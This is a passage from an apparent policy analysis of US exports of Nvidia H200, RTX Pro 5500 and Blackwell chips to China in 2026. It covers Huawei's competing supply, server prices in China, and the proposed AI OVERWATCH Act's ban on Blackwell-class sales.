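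Kress was also interim chief executive that day, so some November reports call Huang Nvidia's former chief. Huang stepped down on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) confirms his return.

Even these limited deliveries could matter for training AI models. Assuming the same 34 percent utilisation as earlier, 10,000 H200s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's in about 33 days. Officials said DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the companies that could buy H200s for training, and the PLA has asked for models from both. The imports therefore go to some of the laboratories whose progress matters most to the military. But the chips may not speed up those laboratories much, because large companies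 already have other Nvidia chips and can rent more abroad.

### Whether imports are taking Huawei's customers

Huang said that Nvidia once had 95 percent of the Chinese market, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). In 2026 he said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei and predicted that Huawei could have "an extraordinary year", according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*.

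"Largely conceded" may be an exaggeration, because IDC estimates that Nvidia still supplied about a third of the accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Almost none of those can have been licensed H200s, because deliveries were negligible until August. Huang also had a reason to stress Huawei's success, which supports the case for letting Nvidia sell more.

eWeek attributes Huawei's rise to the American restrictions, which pushed Chinese companies to develop and buy alternatives. The restrictions surely brought Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. But lifting them in 2026 would not simply send those customers back to Nvidia, because Beijing now limits what they can import and Huawei has more orders than it can fill.

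Prices also point to a shortage. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $840,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Some of the increase reflects buyers' preference for Nvidia's software, but few companies would pay that much if they could easily get enough Ascends. Huawei and other Chinese chip companies have also raised their prices, which would be hard to do if imports were taking many of their customers.

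Much larger sales could change this. McGuire calculated that if 3 million H200s went to China in 2026, Chinese chipmakers could not match the added computing power before 2028 or 2029. By the conversion used above, that many H200s would provide as much computing power as about 5 million average Ascends, nearly four times Huawei's likely output in 2026. Washington wants American sales to take orders from Huawei and SMIC. Only sales on that scale could take many, but they would also give Chinese laboratories far more computing power for the models that the PLA uses.

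Beijing could prevent even that outcome by limiting imports to the demand that Chinese chipmakers can't meet. In the example with a capacity of 1.4 million, it would let in 120,000 chips instead of 300,000, and the domestic fab would lose no sales. Beijing could do this even if the United States had licensed Nvidia to sell more, so it can decide whether Nvidia's chips compete with Huawei's.

Nvidia's cheaper RTX Pro 5500 may be the better test. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with American export rules. The order would cost more than $35 billion at list prices, or nearly $12,000 a card. Its size suggests that Chinese demand for computing power far exceeds what domestic fabs can supply. But if most of the cards arrive and companies use them for inference,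 they could take some of the work that Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese chips. Signs of this would be Huawei cutting its prices or SMIC offering 7nm-class wafers to smaller designers that now have to wait.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is close to limiting how powerful the exported chips can be. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, leads the effort to pass the bill.

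As of 9 December 2026 the measure was not yet law. It was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill, with White House support. This time Huang's testimony increased both parties' support for the controls.

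The act would not end H200 sales. Faisal notes that Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still licenses case by case. Congress may go further, however. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, as saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

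A Blackwell ban would mainly affect civilian laboratories. Chinese buyers value the chips highly, as sellers in the unofficial market ask more than 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of one with H200s. The ban would slow the training of models that the PLA might later use, but SMIC would lose no orders and gain few, because demand for its advanced wafers already exceeds what it can make.

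If the act becomes law in December 2026, the 18 months will end in about June 2028. Chinese fabs may be making many more AI chips by then, particularly if CXMT has solved its memory problems. Congress would then have to check again whether Huawei still has more orders than it can fill, because the case for selling American chips is much stronger if Huawei can fill all its orders.
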